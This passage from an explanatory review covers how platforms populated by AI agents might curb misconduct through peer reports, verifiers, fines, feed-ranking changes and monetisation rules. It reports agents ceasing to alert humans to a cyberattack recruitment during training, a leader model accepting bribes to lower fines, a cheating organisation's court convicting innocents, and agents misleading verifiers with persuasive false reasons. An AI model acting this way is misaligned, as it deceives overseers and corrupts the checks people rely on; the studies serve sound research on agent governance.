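All the methods depend on agents volunteering reports. During Zarov and colleagues' training, agents became less willing to report serious problems to people, though they still refused to take part. In one test, other agents tried to recruit them for a cyberattack. Early in training, at least one agent alerted the humans in charge in 77 percent of runs, but by the end no agent did so in any run. Reporting also collapsed in a second test, while in a third it fell and then recovered. This may be because the training rewarded results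 and never rewarded reporting, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

Ye and Steinhardt suggest paying agents a small bonus for accurate reports, or requiring each agent to review another at regular intervals. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyse a drawback of such bonuses in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, where an auditor checks a model's answers to questions. In their theory, stronger penalties deter bad answers, but an auditor paid for catching them then has less reason to look. On a social platform, the bonus would likewise attract fewer reviewers as offences became rarer, and offences could then increase again. Required reviews would avoid this, but agents would have to check many harmless posts.

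Reporters may also face retaliation. In one experiment in *Guardrails Between Agents*, offenders committed 61 crimes against agents that had successfully reported them. The marketing platform protects reporters by keeping their names secret. However, this also prevents other agents from noticing when one of them keeps making false accusations, so only the platform can hold false reporters to account.

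### Whether the judge can be trusted

The reputation formulas measure how often an agent agrees with the verifier, so they are only as reliable as the verifier. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a sophisticated agent could target the verifier directly, which they did not test. The verifier reads the reporter's reason along with the evidence, so a persuasive but false reason might mislead it.

A dishonest platform would be worse than a careless verifier. *Guardrails Between Agents* tested a town whose agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the court. When that organisation cheated, it upheld all 55 of its own false reports against innocent agents and none of the 42 complaints against its own members. The victims kept reporting and did not try to expel the cheats. A shared record that every organisation could check prevented crimes and false convictions. CoordX, the company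 behind the study, developed this record system and has an interest in its success. The record can prove that one agent punched another but cannot determine whether an advertisement is misleading.

Giving an agent the power to punish creates the risk of bribery. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 public goods games in which one of five agents, the leader, could fine the others and accept payments from them. When the leader was GPT-5.6 Luna and was not told to consider the group, it fined players who contributed nothing 7.7 points on average, but only 1.8 if they had offered it money. Telling it to put the group first reduced these fines to 2.3 and 0.7 points, so offering money still lowered the fine. Claude Haiku 5.5 agents rarely offered bribes, but their leaders often set fines so high that the group lost much of what it had gained from cooperation.

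Publishing the payments and fines did not reliably help. When one player always contributed nothing and offered the leader one point each round, the other players could see it going unpunished, and publishing this information mostly made the group's losses worse. Marketing agents can send private messages too, so a platform that let some of them judge reports would have to watch for similar deals.

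Preventing offences can avoid some of these problems. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared eight sets of rules for 18 trading agents, including reputation scores, fines and formal complaints. The best was mediation, in which a neutral program carries out both sides of a trade so that neither can cheat. The closest equivalent on a social platform is checking posts before they appear. This would protect readers from the first deceptive post as well as later ones, but it would require checking every post, which peer reports are supposed to avoid.

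Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that dividing agents into good and bad is a simplification, and that they varied only how the platform weighs reports. Their mathematical analysis covers one agent that lies at a constant rate, and leaves out groups that coordinate their reports and agents that adapt to their current reputation. They propose testing milder penalties, such as temporary suspensions or showing an agent's posts to fewer users. These would harm wrongly punished agents less, and because punished agents would remain on the platform, researchers could see whether their later posts improved.

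## Changing what the platform ranks, displays and pays for

Peer reports help a platform find posts that break its rules. The platform also decides how much attention permitted posts get, through the order of the feed, the counts shown beside each post and, on some sites, payments to authors. By adjusting these, the platform changes which posts are worth making, without anyone having to judge individual agents.

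Suppose one post gets 100 likes from supporters of one party and none from the other, while a second post gets 30 from each. A feed sorted by total likes puts the first post on top. A bridging algorithm, which favours posts liked across opposing groups, might rank each post by the smaller of its two like counts and put the second on top. An author who wanted readers would then have a reason not to insult either party's supporters. Neither ranking measures accuracy, so a false claim that both sides liked would still do well.

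### Six changes to a simulated platform

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tested six changes to a platform with 500 agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Each agent's persona came from a respondent to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of US voters. The agents could post about news stories, repost and follow one another. An agent's feed held five posts from accounts it followed and five widely reposted ones from other accounts.

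Before any change, about 92 percent of follower links connected agents from the same political group, and the top tenth of agents had at least three quarters of all followers. Strongly partisan agents had slightly more followers and reposts (correlations of 0.11 and 0.09). The table shows the effect of each change, averaged over five runs.

| Change | Followers of the most-followed agent | Main effects |
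|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | |
| Show the newest posts instead of the most reposted | 56 | Attention much more equal, but partisan agents gained influence |
| Favour posts with few reposts | 132 | Attention somewhat more equal |
| Favour posts from the other party | 188 | Little change |
| Favour posts that score high on empathy and reasoning ("bridging attributes") | 168 | Partisan agents lost most of their advantage, but attention became slightly less equal overall |
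| Hide repost and follower counts | 190 | More reposting and following, otherwise little change |
| Hide authors' biographies | 192 | Little change |

Bridging attributes also raised the share of links between political groups the most, from about 8 to 13 percent. The chronological feed strengthened the correlation between partisanship and followers, perhaps because extreme posts stand out more in an unranked feed. But that correlation ranged from 0.01 to 0.14 across the five runs of the unmodified platform, so small changes in it may be due to chance.

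Hiding the counts had little effect, although visible counts strongly affected agents' choices in the song experiment. One likely reason is that the platform still used reposts to fill half of the feed. Popular posts kept their extra exposure even when agents could not see how popular they were.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms and may stem from the basic design of social media. Their results support this for political sorting, which persisted under all six changes, but not for unequal attention. The unmodified platform recommended popular posts, and when the researchers stopped this, the Gini coefficient for followers fell from 0.83 to 0.51.

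They also treat the effects as upper bounds because they made each change more extreme than a commercial platform would. However, the four ranking changes applied only to the five posts from accounts the agent did not follow, so a platform that re-sorted the whole feed might see larger effects.

The experiment shows which posts spread under each rule, but not whether the agents writing them would adapt to that rule. Larooij and Törnberg describe no step in which agents learn how their own posts performed.

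### Bridging with agents and with people

Larooij and Törnberg's version of bridging uses scores from Perspective API, which also rates toxicity, rather than likes from opposing groups, so an agent could climb the ranking by sounding thoughtful. *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier simulation by Törnberg and three colleagues, tested a feed that favoured posts liked by agents with opposing political views. Conversation across political divides was more constructive and less toxic on this feed than on two others. Likes from opponents are harder to get through tone alone, though an owner with agents on both sides could supply them.

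In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested bridging scores from Perspective API on human users. They recruited 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 US election and used a browser extension to change their feeds for up to six months. Ranking posts by bridging scores alone did not detectably reduce hostility towards the other party. Also demoting toxic posts reduced it by 0.042 standard deviations, but the two versions did not differ significantly.

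Across all five rankings in the experiment, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other party shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, so a platform can make its feed less divisive without losing much engagement. However, participants reported slightly worse experiences.

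These small effects don't include any changes creators might make to their posts. The extension changed only what participants saw on their computers, so creators had almost the same audience as before. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a whole platform changed its ranking, because creators would then have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier counts as compassion.

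### Adding news and moving it up the feed

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) tried to get agents to engage more with reliable news. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets, 20 times each. One group saw unmodified feeds. For the others, the researchers replaced two or four tweets with news posts, placed two news posts first and third in the feed, or displayed two news posts as if celebrities had written them. They counted the likes, comments, reposts and follows that news received.

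| Feed | News reactions per feed | News as a share of all reactions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.03 | 1.1 |
| Two news posts added | 0.23 | 7.6 |
| Four news posts added | 0.36 | 12.0 |
| Two added under celebrities' names | 0.35 | 15.0 |
| Two added near the top | 1.62 | 40.8 |

Position had by far the largest effect, and this effect depended little on whether a post was news. In the unmodified feeds, 70 percent of all reactions went to the first three posts, and the top post did equally well whether or not it was news. People also react more to posts at the top, but they scroll through a feed, while the agent receives all 40 posts as one text. Language models are known to treat parts of a long text differently depending on their position, so Li and colleagues warn against relying on the size of this effect. Shuffling the posts in the prompt, while labelling each with its rank, would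 help separate the effect of a post's rank in the feed from that of its place in the prompt.

They compared only the added posts with human data, which came from a field experiment that led YouTube to recommend more news. In that experiment, news's share of recommendations rose by 12.0 percentage points and its share of videos watched rose by 16.3 points, so the increase in viewing was 1.36 times the increase in recommendations. In the simulation, this ratio was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

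The agents' response closely matched people's when two posts were added, but this raised the share of news in the feed by only 4.9 points. Adding four posts raised it by 9.9 points, much nearer to the increase in the human experiment, and the agents' response was then about a fifth weaker than people's. The comparison is also limited because one study measured video watching and the other measured likes. The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its size, and there is no comparable human test of the celebrity names or the higher position.

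Engagement with news is a proxy for being informed. One of the rankings that Stray and colleagues tested added news from credible sources to people's feeds. This ranking reduced hostility between parties by 0.044 standard deviations but had no significant effect on what people knew about the news.

### Letting an algorithm choose the policy

The studies described so far compare rules that researchers wrote in advance. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an algorithm that searches for a good rule by trial and error on simulated users. After each round, the algorithm chooses which posts to recommend to which agents and receives a reward based on the agents' reactions. One neural network predicts the reward for each pairing of agent and post. A second estimates how far that prediction may be too low, which leads the algorithm to try pairings it has little data on.

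Its first objective is to increase interaction between people who disagree, without increasing toxicity. The reward for recommending a post is

½ × |author's stance − reader's stance| × *h* × max(0, 1 − 4 × toxicity),

where stances run from −1 to 1, *h* depends on the type of reaction, and toxicity is the reaction's Perspective API score. If author and reader hold opposite views and *h* is 1, a reply with a toxicity of 0.05 earns 0.8, and one with a toxicity of 0.25 or more earns nothing. A reply to someone who shares the reader's view also earns nothing.

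The second objective is to limit misinformation. Here the algorithm sets the chance that each agent's posts reach others. It gains a point when an agent stops being misinformed and loses one when an agent becomes misinformed.

The table compares the results with the original platform and with two standard trial-and-error methods. The first three columns of figures come from a simulated debate about anti-abortion laws, where a positive stance means support for the laws. The last column comes from a test in which 20 percent of agents began by posting a false claim.

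| Method | Interactions across viewpoints, % | Toxicity | Average stance | Spread of the false claim, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original platform | 4 | 0.056 | 0.01 | 40 |
| ε-greedy | 14 | 0.043 | 0.18 | 26 |
| UCB | 50 | 0.063 | 0.03 | 30 |
| PolicySim | 56 | 0.039 | 0.38 | 24 |

PolicySim did best on each measure it was designed to improve, though its lead over ε-greedy on misinformation was small. But the average agent also moved from neutral to moderate support for anti-abortion laws, which was not part of the objective. This may be chance, since the average stance under PolicySim was almost exactly neutral in a separate comparison in the same paper. Still, a platform using such a system would need to monitor opinions that the reward leaves out, because the system could shift them unintentionally.

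Huang and colleagues also cite a reduced spread of stances as a sign of greater diversity of viewpoints. But the standard deviation they report rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48, and a smaller spread would mean less diversity. The reward also does not encourage agreement, because it is highest when users hold opposite views. A system that maximised it over a long period would therefore earn more reward by keeping users divided.

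### Whether the personas produce the result

Simulated users' reactions may depend on how researchers describe them. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) tested this on the platform built by Larooij and Törnberg, where personas turn survey answers into blunt statements. If a respondent rated a politician or group at 10 or below out of 100, the agent reads that it hates them. If the rating was 90 or above, the agent reads that it loves them. The persona also states the agent's party and vote.

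Agents with full personas followed almost nobody from the other party. When the researchers removed the lists of loves and hates from the personas, then the party and finally the vote, cross-party links rose towards the 21.5 percent found among US state legislators on Twitter. The agents still had an ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and a list of important issues. Removing the same statements only from the biographies that other agents see made little difference, which fits Larooij and Törnberg's result for hidden biographies.

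These tests mainly used the feed that favours posts from the other party, one of the changes that achieved little in the original study. It may have failed there because many agents had instructions to hate the other side. The study tested all six changes with the same kind of personas, so comparisons between them are still informative, but the conclusion that political sorting comes from the platform's design is much weaker. Repeating all six tests with milder personas would show which results hold.

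Choosing the right persona is not straightforward either. When the personas left out the lists of loves and hates, agents' feelings about the parties matched the survey, but the agents still followed almost nobody from the other side. Removing enough detail from the personas to make the agents follow others realistically left their feelings milder than those of the people they represented.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) extends the criticism to simulations of human society in general. It sets out six requirements, whose initials give the name:

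- **Profile:** agents differ from one another.
- **Interaction:** they respond to each other, not to a summary written by the researcher.
- **Memory:** they keep and update a record of what happened.
- **Minimal control:** the prompt does not tell them to show the behaviour under study.
- **Unawareness:** the model cannot tell what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the results with data on people, not only with a theory.

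Of 576 studies, 91 percent failed at least one requirement and only 14 met all six. Language models identified the purpose of the experiment in 65 percent of cases. They also rated about half of the prompts as steering agents too much, but their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers, so that figure is rough.

The researchers then reran five published simulations under stricter conditions. In one, about fake news, the original prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. Without that line, the share of agents who believed the news fell from 56 to 33 percent. The effects in three other simulations also weakened or changed, but in the fifth a few agents still collected many of the friendships. Unequal popularity may therefore depend less on the wording of prompts than polarisation does.

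The intervention studies address only part of this criticism. Larooij and Törnberg got similar patterns from their unmodified platform with two other models, so the patterns are probably not a quirk of GPT-4o-mini, but this does not rule out the personas as a cause. Li and colleagues gave their agents little more than a name, age, gender and education, so the personas contained no instruction to love or hate anyone. They also compared one intervention with human data.

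Huang and colleagues trained their agents on real users' posts and actions, which raised the share of actions the agents predicted correctly from 61 to 66 percent. This is evidence about individual users, but not about how a crowd reacts to a new policy. For crowds, they show that the agents' average opinion on abortion moved as they expected after major news, but they do not show that it matched polls.

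The objection is weaker for a site such as Moltbook, where the users are agents, because a simulation would not need to reproduce human voters. It would still need the models and instructions that owners actually use.

### Withholding pay from mass-produced videos

Platforms that pay authors can also change incentives by limiting which content earns money. YouTube does not allow channels to earn money from "inauthentic" content, which it defines as mass-produced or repetitive. Its examples include AI-generated videos made from generic templates without the creator's own insights. The rule does not ban AI, and channels may reuse a format if the substance of each video differs.

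A violation can cost the whole channel its income. Suppose a channel has 1,000 templated videos that each earn $1 a month, and a reviewer catches one. Withholding pay for that video alone would cost the owner $1 a month, while withholding it for the whole channel would cost $1,000 a month. The difference matters because YouTube's reviewers cannot check every video and may concentrate on the newest and most viewed ones. A wrong decision would cost an honest creator with the same earnings just as much.

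According to Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid*, YouTube later named three kinds of content that cannot earn money: repetitive videos, shock content, and AI personas on sensitive topics. These guidelines affect revenue, not whether the videos stay online. They therefore do little to deter a channel owner who wants to sell a product or spread a political message and does not depend on YouTube's payments.

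When the rule works, it works by influencing the owner. The owner could respond by making better videos, or by asking the model that writes the scripts to vary the template enough to satisfy a reviewer.

YouTube's policy page doesn't say how many channels have lost income or whether they then posted less. Comparing uploads before and after the policy update would be hard to interpret, because YouTube describes both the July 2025 wording and the later guidance as clarifications of existing rules. The company could learn more by reviewing a random selection of similar channels earlier than the rest and comparing what the two groups upload next.
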